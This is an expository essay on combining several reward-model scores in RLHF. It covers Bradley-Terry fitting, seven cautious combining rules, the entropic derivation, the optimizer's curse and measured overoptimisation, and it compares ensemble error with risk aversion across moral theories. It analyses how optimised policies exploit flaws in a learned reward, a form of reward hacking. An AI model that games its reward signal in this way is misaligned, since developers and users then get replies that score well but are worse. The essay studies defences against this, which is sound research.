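# Pessimism about reward-model error and risk aversion across moral theories

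## Reward models, moral theories and why their scores are combined

A reward model is a learned function that scores a response to a prompt. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers fit a reward model to people's judgements about which of two responses is better, then train a language model to produce responses that score well. The standard method uses one reward model. Some systems use several, and their developers have to choose a rule for combining the scores into one number. A cautious rule, such as taking the lowest score, lowers a response's score when the reward models disagree about it.

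Machine-learning researchers have defended cautious rules as protection against faulty reward models, and moral philosophers have debated rules of the same form as guidance for people who do not know which moral theory is correct. The formulas can be identical, but the reasons for adopting them are quite different.

### Fitting a reward model to comparisons

Given a prompt $x$, a language model assigns a probability $\pi(y \mid x)$ to every possible response $y$. In RLHF, this distribution is called the policy. After training the model on a large body of text and on example answers, developers collect comparisons in which a labeller sees two responses to the same prompt and marks the better one. The main reason for using comparisons, according to Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), is that people find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write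 a good one. The chosen response is only the better of the two, and sometimes both are wrong.

Turning comparisons into scores takes an assumption about how choices arise from quality, and the usual one is the Bradley-Terry model. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, derive it from noisy choice. Each response has a true reward $r(x,y)$, the labeller perceives that reward plus a random error, and the labeller picks whichever response looks better. If the errors are independent draws from a standard Gumbel distribution (a bell-like curve with a longer right tail), the probability of choosing $y_1$ over $y_2$ is

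$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

With a gap of 0, labellers are equally likely to choose either response. They choose the better response about 73% of the time with a gap of 1, and about 88% with a gap of 2.

To fit the model, developers take a pretrained language model, remove the layer that predicts the next word and put in its place a small layer that outputs one number. They then adjust the parameters $\theta$ to minimise the average of

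$$-\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_c) - r_\theta(x,y_r)\big)$$

over the dataset, where $y_c$ is the chosen response and $y_r$ the rejected one. This is logistic regression on score differences, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes. The method remains in use for large systems: *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) describes a reward model built in this way from a 72-billion-parameter language model, with a single pass over the data because longer training gave no better results.

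Only the differences between the resulting scores are meaningful. Adding the same constant to every score leaves each predicted choice unchanged, so the data cannot determine a single reward function unless someone fixes the score of a reference response. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper behind the InstructGPT models, shifts all the scores so that the answers labellers wrote have an average score of zero.

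The gap between two reward scores is the log odds that a labeller will choose one response over the other. It therefore measures how reliably people prefer a response, which can differ from how much better that response is. People may agree almost unanimously about a trivial difference. *From Approximation to Emergence* therefore treats a reward model as a proxy and recommends judging it by its accuracy on held-out comparisons, its calibration and the behaviour it produces downstream, rather than reading its raw score as an absolute utility.

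### Training a language model against the score

With a reward $R(x,y)$ in hand, the developer looks for a policy that earns a high average score without straying too far from a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the same language model as it stood before this stage of training. The objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[R(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big).$$

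The second term contains the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over responses from the new policy. It is zero when the two policies coincide and large when the new policy often produces responses that the reference policy would almost never produce. The constant $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalizes divergence from the reference policy. Lambert reports that most RLHF implementations still used a penalty of this kind in 2026.

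The objective has an exact solution, which Zeng and colleagues give as

$$\pi^{*}(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\big(R(x,y)/\beta\big)}{Z(x)},$$

where $Z(x)$ is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to one. Training therefore reweights the old policy by an exponential of the reward. Take two responses that the reference policy produces equally often, with a reward gap of 1 between them. At $\beta = 1$ the new policy produces the higher-scoring one 73% of the time. At $\beta = 0.1$ the odds in its favour are $e^{10}$, or about 22,000 to 1. If the gap of 1 was a mistake on the reward model's part, the same exponent has magnified the mistake. (A constant added to every score does no harm here, since it cancels against $Z(x)$.)

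Nobody can sum over all possible texts to find $Z(x)$, so developers approximate the solution with a reinforcement learning algorithm. A common choice is proximal policy optimization (PPO), which samples responses, scores them and changes the policy in small steps.

Best-of-n sampling reaches a similar end without any training. The developer draws $n$ responses from the unchanged language model, scores them all and returns the one with the highest score. The method also has a KL divergence from the original policy, for which Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, use the formula

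$$\mathrm{KL}_{\text{bon}} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

Ten samples give about 1.4 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms), and 12,500 samples, the most that their computing budget allowed, give about 8.4. The number of samples needed grows exponentially with distance from the original policy. *Test-time reward-guided alignment of language models by importance sampling on pre-logit space* (2025) cites a proof that best-of-n asymptotically optimises the penalised objective.

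Either way, optimising strongly for the learned score finds responses that the reward model overrates as well as responses that deserve their high scores. Past some point, the learned score keeps rising while true quality falls. This is called overoptimisation, and the usual defence is a KL penalty.

### Why a developer might hold several reward models

Both methods need a single number for each response. A developer with $K$ reward models has scores $R_1, \dots, R_K$ and must supply a rule $f$ that combines them into the reward used in the objective, $R = f(R_1, \dots, R_K)$. A developer can end up with several reward models in at least two quite different ways.

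One is to train the same reward model repeatedly. Coste and colleagues trained five on identical data with identical settings and changed only the random seed, which altered the starting values of the scoring layer and the order in which the examples arrived. The members of such a reward-model ensemble all estimate one target. In this experiment the target even exists as an object, since a larger reward model with 7 billion parameters supplied the preference labels in place of people. The small reward models predicted between 60% and 75% of held-out comparisons correctly, so there was plenty of room for them to be wrong, and wrong in different places. Once the scores share a common zero, each member has the form

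$$R_i(x,y) = R^{*}(x,y) + e_i(x,y),$$

with the same true reward $R^{*}$ for all of them and a separate error $e_i$ for each.

The other way is to train one reward model per principle. A developer could write down several principles or moral theories, have labellers judge every pair of responses by one of them at a time, and fit a separate model to each set of judgements. Ordinary preference data runs such considerations together. Lambert describes reward modelling as, at best, the compression of many dimensions into a single scalar, and holding the principles apart postpones that compression until somebody has to choose $f$. *UltraFeedback* (2023), a collection of ratings written by AI systems, goes part of the way: it scores responses on separate aspects, honesty among them, but it trains a single reward model and so does not keep the aspects apart in training. For a set of principle-specific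 reward models the decomposition is

$$R_i(x,y) = V_i(x,y) + e_i(x,y),$$

where $V_i$ is what principle $i$ really implies about the response. The errors are still there, but the target now carries an index.

### Moral uncertainty and expected choiceworthiness

Philosophers have studied the problem of conflicting evaluations under the name of moral uncertainty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* defines it as uncertainty about fundamental moral principles rather than about morally relevant facts. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, give the example of Alice, who could spend £20 on a restaurant meal or on bed nets that would protect eight children from malaria for two years. Even if Alice knows everything the money would do, she may not know whether she is obliged to give it away, because she does not know how strong her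 duties to distant strangers are.

Their framework gives the decision-maker a credence $p_i$ in each moral theory, a degree of belief between 0 and 1 that the theory is correct. Each theory in turn assigns options a choiceworthiness, the strength of the reasons for choosing them. Where the theories supply numbers on a common scale, the rule that MacAskill and colleagues defend as the default is to maximize expected choiceworthiness (MEC), that is, to choose the option with the highest value of

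$$\sum_i p_i R_i(y),$$

writing $R_i(y)$ for the choiceworthiness of option $y$ on theory $i$.

A case from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows how the rule works. Someone has 49% credence that animals of a certain species have moral standing, and could benefit a human being very slightly by massively harming those animals. The encyclopedia gives no figures for the stakes, so the ones below are hypothetical.

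| Option | No moral standing ($p_1 = 0.51$) | Moral standing ($p_2 = 0.49$) | Expected choiceworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the benefit | +1 | −100 | −48.49 |
| Forgo it | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Someone who followed only the more probable theory would take the benefit. MEC favours forgoing it because the possible wrong is so much larger than the possible gain.

This verdict involves no risk aversion. MEC weights each theory only by its credence, and the 49% theory prevails only because the loss it assigns to taking the benefit is large. If the −100 were −1, the expected choiceworthiness of taking the benefit would be 0.51 − 0.49 = 0.02, and MEC would favour taking it. A person who accepted these figures and still refused because one of the theories condemns the act would be giving that theory weight beyond its credence. That is moral risk aversion, and it needs an argument beyond MEC.

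Philosophers dispute MEC itself, partly because the table puts +1 on one theory and −100 on the other on the same scale without justifying it. In the encyclopedia's trolley case, an agent can save five people by killing one, and she splits her credence evenly between classical utilitarianism and a theory that absolutely forbids killing the innocent. MEC can't be applied until someone specifies whether four net deaths under utilitarianism matter more or less than breaking the prohibition under the other theory. This is called an intertheoretic comparison, and neither theory provides it.

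Many moral theories fix choiceworthiness only up to a choice of zero and unit, as MacAskill and colleagues explain. Reward models have a similar problem, because Bradley-Terry training leaves the zero open and takes the unit from the noise in the labellers' choices. The scores of two principle-specific reward models can therefore look comparable simply because the same training code produced both models.

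### Error or conflict

Suppose a user asks for help wording a white lie to spare a friend some grief. Two reward models score the draft reply at +3 and −3. The average is 0 and the minimum is −3 regardless of which models produced the scores, because $f$ takes only numbers as input.

If the two models differ only in their random seeds, at least one of their scores for the reply is badly wrong. Better data and training would bring the scores together, and in the meantime the low score is a sign that the high one may be an error which the optimiser is about to exploit. But if one model scores replies by their effect on people's welfare and the other by a duty not to deceive, both scores may be exactly right, and perfecting the models would leave the gap unchanged. If the duty-based score is the lower one, a developer who takes the minimum lets that duty determine the result, however little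 credence anyone has in it.

So the central question about any such set of scores is this: when they disagree, is the disagreement a sign that some of them are mistaken, or is it a conflict between values that would remain if every model were accurate? In the notation above, it asks what happens to the spread of $R_1, \dots, R_K$ as every $e_i$ shrinks to zero. With a shared $R^{*}$ the spread disappears. With separate $V_i$ it settles at the differences between the principles. ("Value" here has its moral sense. Lambert warns that the RLHF literature also uses the word for a numerical estimate of future reward, and does not always keep the two apart.)

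This distinction is easy to confuse with the one statisticians draw between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, and more data or a better model can reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty is randomness in the outcomes themselves. For example, in the Bradley-Terry model, 27% of choices favor the lower-reward option even when the reward gap is known to be exactly 1.

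Values can conflict even when there is no missing knowledge or randomness. People can know exactly how a welfare principle and a duty of honesty each rate the white lie, and the two ratings will still differ.

Real preference data is not sorted into these categories. Coste and colleagues put typical agreement between human annotators at 60% to 75%, and they imitate the disagreement by mislabelling a quarter of their comparisons. This is a reasonable way to represent carelessness and close calls, but a poor way to represent annotators who hold different principles. Those annotators would disagree repeatedly on the same kinds of prompt, and collecting more labels would only make the pattern clearer.

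A person who is unsure which of two moral theories is correct lacks knowledge of which one to follow, so some would classify the whole conflict as epistemic uncertainty. However, more comparisons labelled according to either theory would clarify what that theory implies without making her any less unsure which theory to follow.

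## The formulas that combine several scores into one

Suppose five reward models score two replies to the same prompt. Reply A receives (6, 6, 6, 6, 1), and reply B receives 4 from all five. Three of the seven rules defined below give A the higher score, and the other four favor B.

### Seven rules

The weights $p_i$ in these formulas are positive and add up to 1. For five training runs of one reward model, each weight would normally be 1/5. For moral theories, the weights are credences.

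The mean is $\mu = \sum_i p_i R_i$, which is the same as MEC when the weights are credences. The median is the middle score when the scores are sorted, so one outlier can't change it much. The minimum, $\min_i R_i$, doesn't depend on the weights. *On the Sample Complexity of Discounted Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2026) describes the worst case as arguably the most risk-averse measure, because it doesn't depend on anything else about the distribution.

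The variance penalty subtracts a multiple of the members' variance from their mean:

$$f = \mu - \lambda \sum_i p_i (R_i - \mu)^2.$$

Reply A has a mean of 5 and a variance of 4. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the value that Coste and colleagues found to work best in best-of-n sampling, it scores 3. Some papers subtract the standard deviation instead of the variance, including *Helping or Herding?* (2023) and *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Efficient Reward Model Ensemble* (2024). Subtracting half a standard deviation would give A a score of 4, the same as B, so a constant from one paper can't simply be reused in another.

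The lower quantile at level $\alpha$ is the lowest score $s$ for which the members scoring $s$ or less hold at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the weight:

$$Q_\alpha = \min\Big\{ s : \sum_{i:\,R_i \le s} p_i \ge \alpha \Big\}.$$

CVaR is the average of the worst fraction $\alpha$ of the scores. Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, showed that a simple optimisation yields it. They wrote about financial losses, so the signs here are reversed:

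$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha = \max_m \Big\{ m - \frac{1}{\alpha} \sum_i p_i \max(m - R_i,\, 0) \Big\}.$$

At 40%, CVaR averages the worst two of five equally weighted members. At one third, it counts the lowest member in full and two thirds of the next. Rockafellar and Uryasev assumed a distribution without jumps, which five separate scores do not have, but *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions* extends the theory to discrete cases. (CVaR is also a special case of risk-weighted expected value, a rule from the debate about moral risk.)

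CVaR can also refer to something else in RLHF. In *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026), one reward model scores all the responses that a policy produces, and CVaR is the average over the worst fraction of them. Here, CVaR averages over reward models for a fixed response.

Last comes the entropic rule,

$$f = -\beta \log \sum_i p_i\, e^{-R_i/\beta}.$$

The exponential gives low scores extra influence, and a smaller $\beta$ gives them more.

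### The two replies under each rule

| Rule | Reply A | Reply B | Higher score | Implied weight on A's score of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 6 | 4 | A | 0 |
| One-third quantile | 6 | 4 | A | 0 |
| Mean | 5 | 4 | A | 0.20 |
| 40% CVaR | 3.5 | 4 | B | 0.50 |
| Variance penalty, $\lambda = 0.5$ | 3 | 4 | B | 0.60 |
| Entropic rule, $\beta = 1$ | 2.58 | 4 | B | 0.68 |
| Minimum | 1 | 4 | B | 1 |

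The last column gives the weight on the low score that would make an ordinary average of 6 and 1 produce the same result. B wins whenever that weight exceeds 0.40. The outcome also depends on the constants. For example, A overtakes B under the entropic rule once $\beta$ rises above about 2.6. *A Reductions Approach to Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2024) describes a blend of the mean and CVaR. An equal blend here would give A 4.25 and put it ahead of B again.

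The quantile and CVaR fall on opposite sides, although both sound like measures of the worst cases. They differ because the quantile is only the score at one position in the ranking and ignores how bad the scores below that position are. The lone dissenter holds 20% of the weight, so it lies entirely below the one-third mark. If its score fell from 1 to −100, A's quantile would stay at 6 and A's 40% CVaR would fall to −47. The difference in level (one third against 40%) doesn't explain the split, since A's quantile is still 6 at 40% and its CVaR at one third is 3.

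The quantile rule and CVaR would behave much more alike if the scores were normally distributed. Rockafellar and Uryasev's formulas would then put each a fixed number of standard deviations from the mean, which at the one-third level is about 0.43 for the quantile and 1.09 for CVaR. The two rules diverge on A because its scores are lopsided.

### The same table read twice

Suppose first that the members are five training runs of one model. Reply A then has a single true reward, and each run's score is an estimate of it. For simplicity, assume that either the four high scores are right or the low one is. B is the better choice only if the low score has more than a 40% chance of being right. Because the runs share their training data, all four high scores may reflect the same mistake, so their agreement may be weaker evidence for A than it looks. A developer can check this by asking labellers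 to rate a batch of replies with the same pattern of scores and counting how often the low score was right. If it was right for 60% of the replies, caution was justified.

Now suppose the members are five moral theories, with 20% credence in each and scores already on a common scale. Four theories rate A two points above B, and the fifth rates it three points below. B still comes out ahead only if the fifth theory gets more than 40% of the weight. All five scores may be accurate, in which case labellers can't justify that extra weight by finding errors. Choosing B while keeping the 20% credence is therefore moral risk aversion.

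The table is identical in the two cases, and, as with the white lie, nothing in the numbers reveals which one applies.

Developers have already carried the formulas from one setting to the other. In *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning from AI Feedback*, Williams (2024) trained separate preference models for principles such as factuality, toxicity and empathy. He combined their scores with several rules, including the minimum, the median, the one-third quantile and the variance penalty in the form Coste and colleagues had used for repeated training runs. He kept the name "uncertainty-weighted optimization" and described the variance as uncertainty, although a reply can be truthful and unkind without anyone being uncertain about either. He also described the quantile as taking several low rewards into account at once, which is closer to CVaR, but his formula picks out a single score. For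 reply A, the quantile is 6 and CVaR is 3.

### One expression behind three of the rules

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derived the mean, the minimum and the variance penalty from the entropic rule. They begin by replacing the single score with a probability distribution $p(r \mid x,y)$ over what the reward might be. They then imagine an adversary who chooses another distribution $Q$ to make the expected reward as low as possible, and who pays for moving away from $p$:

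$$\tilde r(x,y) = \min_Q \Big\{ \mathbb{E}_Q[r] + \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q \,\|\, p) \Big\}.$$

The adversary's best choice is $Q^*(r) \propto p(r)\,e^{-r/\beta}$. Substituting it back gives the entropic rule, $-\beta \log \mathbb{E}_p[e^{-r/\beta}]$. For reply A with $\beta = 1$, the adversary raises the weight on the low score from 20% to about 97%. The expected score drops to 1.13, and the penalty for changing the weights adds 1.45, for a total of 2.58. Williams's "soft max-min" rule uses the same weights without the penalty, so it would give A 1.13.

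When $\beta$ is very large the adversary can't afford to move at all, and the result is the mean. As $\beta$ approaches zero, moving becomes free, all the weight goes to the lowest score, and the result is the minimum. In between, the expression expands into a series,

$$\tilde r = \mu - \frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta} + \frac{\kappa_3}{6\beta^2} - \cdots,$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance and $\kappa_3$, the third central moment, measures how lopsided the distribution is. If the distribution is normal, every term after the variance vanishes. What remains is exactly the variance penalty, with $\lambda = 1/(2\beta)$.

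Hahami and colleagues present this value of $\lambda$ as a principled default that removes the need to tune the constant. It removes that need only if the adversary's $\beta$ equals the $\beta$ that limits how far the policy may drift from the reference policy. They acknowledge that the two constants serve different purposes and that they set them equal for simplicity, so the developer still has to choose a number.

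The algebra also doesn't show that caution is right. The same paper's Bayesian derivation, which has no adversary, gives $\beta \log \mathbb{E}_p[e^{r/\beta}]$. This is never below the mean, so uncertainty raises the reward instead of lowering it. The paper adopts the pessimistic version to stop the policy from exploiting errors in the reward model.

Their paper also identifies a fault in the variance penalty, which can give a reply a lower score than any member gave it. At $\beta = 0.25$ the matching constant is $\lambda = 2$, and reply A scores 5 − 8 = −3, even though no member scored it below 1. A reply that all five members scored at 0 would rank above it. The exact entropic rule gives reply A 1.40. Hahami and colleagues show the same fault with ten members, eight of which score a suspect response high and two low. They conclude that no distribution over the members' own scores could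 justify such a result.

*An axiomatic foundation for optimized certainty equivalents* (2026) helps to explain the fault. CVaR, the entropic rule and the variance penalty all fit one template,

$$f = \max_m \Big\{ m - \sum_i p_i\, \ell(m - R_i) \Big\},$$

and differ only in the loss function $\ell$. For CVaR and the entropic rule, $\ell$ never increases as a score improves. For the variance penalty it is quadratic, so a score far above the average can pull the result down just as a score far below it does.

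Adding more terms of the series does not reliably reduce the error. At $\beta = 1$, the $\kappa_3$ term moves A from 3 to 1, further from the exact 2.58, though at $\beta = 5$ the same term helps. Hahami and colleagues suggest such corrections for larger ensembles but recommend stopping at the variance for small ones, since with five members even the variance estimate has a relative error of about 71%.

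### Which premises survive when the members are theories

Credences form a probability distribution, so each step of the derivation is also mathematically valid for moral theories. However, some of the original reasons for taking those steps don't apply to them.

One premise is that the members are a sample. Hahami and colleagues therefore divide the sum of squares by $K-1$ rather than $K$, the usual correction when estimating a variance from a few draws, and this lowers A from 3 to 2.5. Five theories with stated credences are not draws from anything. They are the whole distribution, and its variance is exactly 4. A score below the lowest member also looks different in the two settings. The true reward of a reply could lie below all five estimates of it, so −3 is at least a possible value. If the members are theories, −3 is a rating that no theory on the list gives. (Someone who suspects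 that the list omits the correct theory could resist this point, but would then have to say what the missing theory might be like.)

The normal distribution is also harder to justify for moral theories than for ensembles. Hahami and colleagues infer from the variance penalty's success in experiments that the scores in an ensemble are, in practice, distributed reasonably symmetrically around a single peak. There is no similar evidence for a handful of moral theories, and little reason to expect any.

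Linking $\beta$ to the KL penalty makes no sense for moral theories, because how far a language model may drift from its starting point has no bearing on how averse anyone should be to moral risk. $\beta$ also depends on the unit of the scores, so if every score is doubled, $\beta$ must be doubled to preserve the same choices. *Axiomatic Foundations of Multiplier Preferences* (Strzalecki, 2011) proved this for the corresponding rule in economics.

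The adversary is the hardest premise to assess. With training runs, it represents the possibility that the estimates are wrong in the direction that hurts most. With theories, the adversary shifts the credences, so the natural interpretation is a person who doubts her own 20% and wants to be safe if the right figure is much higher. But the entropic rule is equivalent to maximising the expected value of $-e^{-R/\beta}$, a curve on which losses matter more than gains of the same size. Strzalecki's paper therefore offers another interpretation, in which she trusts her credences completely and is simply averse to risk. If every option's result depends only on which theory is correct, both interpretations rank the options identically, so her choices can't show which is true of her. Strzalecki points out that telling them apart requires a second source of uncertainty, such as a lottery with known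 odds. Someone who distrusts her credences will be more cautious when the outcome depends on them than when it depends on a lottery with the same probabilities, while someone who is simply averse to risk will treat the two alike.

Principle-specific reward models raise both doubts at once, since each model may misjudge its own principle and the credences across principles may be off as well. Hashidate (2026), in *The Uniqueness of Exponential Second-Order Expected Utility*, analyses a problem with this structure, in which an investor distrusts each of two economic forecasts and also distrusts the weights she puts on them. Call the price of doubting a forecast $\theta_1$ and the price of doubting the weights $\theta_2$. For small spreads, her criterion is approximately

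$$\mu - \frac{\text{average variance within each forecast}}{2\theta_1} - \frac{\text{variance between the forecasts' means}}{2\theta_2}.$$

Hashidate proves that a single entropic penalty can replace the pair only when $\theta_1 = \theta_2$. For reward models, this means a developer who pools all the scores and picks one $\beta$ is exactly as cautious about moral disagreement as about estimation error. A developer who wants strong protection against error and no moral risk aversion needs a small $\theta_1$ and an infinite $\theta_2$, which means applying the entropic rule within each principle and then taking the credence-weighted mean of the results.

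## Pessimism about estimation error: the argument and the experiments

When the members of an ensemble all estimate one true reward, $R^*$, with some error, the case for a cautious combining rule rests on two claims. First, an optimiser tends to find responses whose rewards the members overestimate. Second, the members disagree most about the responses they estimate badly, so a penalty for disagreement falls mainly on overestimates.

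Arithmetic alone shows that selection favours overestimates. Whether disagreement identifies the bad estimates is an empirical question, and experiments have found that it identifies some errors but not others.

### Why the highest score is usually too high

Suppose a language model writes 100 equally good replies, each with a true reward of 0. A reward model scores each reply with an independent, normally distributed error with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The reward model has no general tendency to score replies too high, but the highest of the 100 scores will still be about 2.5 on average, entirely because of error.

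The figure comes from the distribution of a maximum. The highest of $n$ scores lies below $v$ only if all $n$ of them do, which happens with probability $\Phi(v)^n$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution of a standard normal variable and $\varphi$ its density. The average maximum is therefore

$$\int v \, n\, \Phi(v)^{n-1} \varphi(v)\, dv.$$

This gives 0.85 for 3 replies, 1.54 for 10, 2.51 for 100 and about 3.9 for 12,500.

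Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer’s Curse*, gave the effect its name. They were writing about decision analysts, who estimate the value of each option open to a client and recommend the one with the highest estimate. Such a client should expect disappointment even if every individual estimate is unbiased. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer’s Curse*, gives a short proof. Let $\hat y$ be the reply with the highest score and $y^*$ the reply that is truly best. The score of $\hat y$ is at least as high as that of $y^*$, and its true reward is no higher, so

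$$R(\hat y) - R^*(\hat y) \;\ge\; R(y^*) - R^*(y^*).$$

The scores don't affect which reply is truly best, so the right-hand side averages zero. The left-hand side, the amount by which the winning reply's score exceeds its true value, must therefore average at least zero.

The overrating shrinks when the replies differ in quality. With three replies whose true rewards are −1, 0 and 1, the reward model picks the best one 73% of the time and overrates its pick by 0.54 on average. (The original paper printed 0.22. Smith and Winkler's *Correction* (2007) traced the mistake to their simulation and found that the disappointment fades more slowly than they had reported.)

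If the 100 replies are equally good, a developer who picks the one with the highest score overestimates its quality but loses nothing by choosing it. The developer ends up with a worse reply when errors in the scores are large enough to outweigh real differences in quality.

### What averaging removes and what it leaves

Averaging several reward models reduces the error in each score, and so reduces the overrating. How much it helps depends on whether the members make the same mistakes. Write each member's error about a reply as a part that all members share plus a part of its own, with variances $\rho$ and $1-\rho$. Each error then has a variance of 1, and $\rho$ is the correlation between any two members' errors. In the mean of $K$ members, the shared part survives intact and the separate parts partly cancel:

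$$\operatorname{Var}(\text{error of the mean}) = \rho + \frac{1-\rho}{K}.$$

The table applies this formula to the 100 equally good replies. One reward model alone would overrate its favourite by 2.51.

| Correlation $\rho$ | Average variance among the members' scores | Error variance of a five-member mean | Overrating with 5 members | Overrating with unlimited members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.20 | 1.12 | 0 |
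| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.60 | 1.94 | 1.77 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.84 | 2.30 | 2.24 |

At a correlation of 0.8, even an unlimited number of members would remove only about a tenth of the overrating. The second column is more worrying for a developer who relies on disagreement, because the spread among the members measures only the errors they make separately. As the members share more of their errors, their scores move closer together while the error in their mean grows.

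A different kind of shared error is harmless. If a reward model scores every reply to a prompt one point too high, the ranking of the replies doesn't change. Smith and Winkler observed the same for projects whose estimated values all depend on one uncertain figure, such as the amount of oil in a field. Positive correlation between the errors for different options reduces the disappointment. This differs from correlation between ensemble members' errors about the same reply, which averaging can't remove.

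### Why a correct posterior mean needs no penalty

Smith and Winkler proposed a Bayesian remedy. The analyst starts with a prior distribution over the true values, treats each estimate as a noisy measurement, and chooses the option with the highest posterior mean, which is the average true value given all the estimates.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the formula for a normally distributed true reward with independent, normally distributed error. If the error averages zero,

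$$\mathbb{E}[R^* \mid R] = m + \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + s^2}\,(R - m),$$

where $m$ and $\tau^2$ are the mean and variance of true rewards and $s^2$ is the variance of the error. The fraction pulls each score towards the mean, and it pulls harder when the error is large. For the 100 equally good replies $\tau^2$ is zero, so the formula correctly predicts a true reward of 0 for the winner. If true rewards and errors both have a variance of 1, the best of 100 scores averages 3.55 and the reply behind it has a true reward of 1.77.

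Choosing by the posterior mean removes the optimizer's curse completely. The scores determine which reply the developer picks, and given the scores, that reply's average true reward is its posterior mean by definition. Selection therefore adds no bias for a penalty to correct. The RLHF objective doesn't require a penalty either, because the reward enters it only as an average. A developer who wants the highest expected true reward can substitute the posterior mean for the reward and train as usual.

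If every reply has the same error variance, the correction lowers the developer's expectations without changing the ranking. Subtracting the same penalty from every score doesn't change the ranking either. Pessimism can improve a choice only when some scores are less reliable than others.

Suppose a familiar kind of reply scores 2 with an error variance of 0.25, and a strange one scores 3 with an error variance of 4. If true rewards have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, the posterior means are 1.6 for the familiar reply and 0.6 for the strange one, so the familiar reply is the better choice. A developer who doesn't know how to calculate a posterior could reach the same decision by subtracting a multiple of the error's standard deviation from each score. Any multiple above two thirds gives the familiar reply the higher adjusted score.

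Suppose the developer has the correct posterior means but still subtracts a penalty. A strange reply that scored 9 would have a posterior mean of 1.8 and a posterior standard deviation of 0.89, against 1.6 and 0.45 for the familiar reply. Subtracting one standard deviation from each gives 0.91 and 1.15, so the developer picks the familiar reply. This gives up 0.2 of expected true reward to reduce uncertainty, and it can't be justified as a correction to the estimates, because they are already correct. In an ensemble, then, pessimism substitutes for a correction that the developer doesn't know how to make, and doesn't rest on any preference for safety.

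Ben-Haim objects to the Bayesian remedy by asking where the probability distributions come from. This is even harder to answer for reward models, because optimisation produces replies unlike those in the training data, and a developer has little evidence about how large the errors are on those replies.

### Lower confidence bounds

Pessimism also has a justification that requires no prior. Suppose each score comes with a margin $w(y)$, and every true reward lies within its margin. A developer who picks the reply with the highest value of $R(y) - w(y)$ can be sure that its true reward is at least

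$$R(\hat y) - w(\hat y) \;\ge\; R(y^*) - w(y^*) \;\ge\; R^*(y^*) - 2w(y^*).$$

The cautious developer's loss compared with the best reply is at most twice the margin on the best reply, however unreliable the other scores are. A developer who picks the highest raw score can lose up to $w(y^*) + w(\hat y)$, the margin on the best reply plus the margin on the reply picked. If the margin is 0.5 for the best reply and 5 for a strange reply with the highest raw score, the cautious developer loses at most 1, while the other can lose 5.5.

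In practice the margins hold only with some probability, such as 95%, and statisticians call $R(y) - w(y)$ a lower confidence bound. Taking the minimum over an ensemble, or the mean minus a penalty for disagreement, is an attempt to construct such a bound from the members' scores. Both methods work only if the members disagree enough to cover the real error.

### Measuring the rise and fall of true quality

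Most later experiments build on Gao and colleagues' measurement of overoptimisation. Because human labels are expensive, they used the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT as a "gold" standard in place of people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. They held out 10% for testing and trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the rest. Then they optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter language model against each smaller reward model and tracked its score from the gold model.

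The gold score rose and later fell. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the original policy, they found that two curves fitted the results:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

Here $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted constants that differ between the two methods ($\beta$ is not the KL penalty). For best-of-n sampling, $\alpha$ is the initial rate of improvement, and the gold score peaks at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples, then tested it on up to 60,000. Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$, so the decline came later. More training data also helped, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that Gao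 and colleagues did not find an explicit law for the effect of data.

They also tested the usual defence, a KL penalty. At a given distance from the original policy, it raised the learned score without measurably improving the gold score, so its effect was much like stopping training early. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

The optimizer's curse explains only part of the pattern. In the posterior-mean formula, the expected true reward always increases with the score, so independent normal noise can slow the improvement but can't reverse it. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to responses outside the reward model's training distribution. For example, if longer answers won throughout the training data, the reward model may keep rewarding length after extra words stop helping.

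A hypothetical example produces the same shape. Suppose the true quality of ordinary replies is normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the reward model scores them perfectly. One reply in 1,000 is unusual, with a score of 5 but a true quality of −2.

| Samples $n$ | Average learned score of the winner | Average true reward of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.6 | 1.5 |
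| 100 | 2.7 | 2.1 |
| 1,000 | 4.4 | −0.1 |
| 10,000 | 5.0 | −2.0 |

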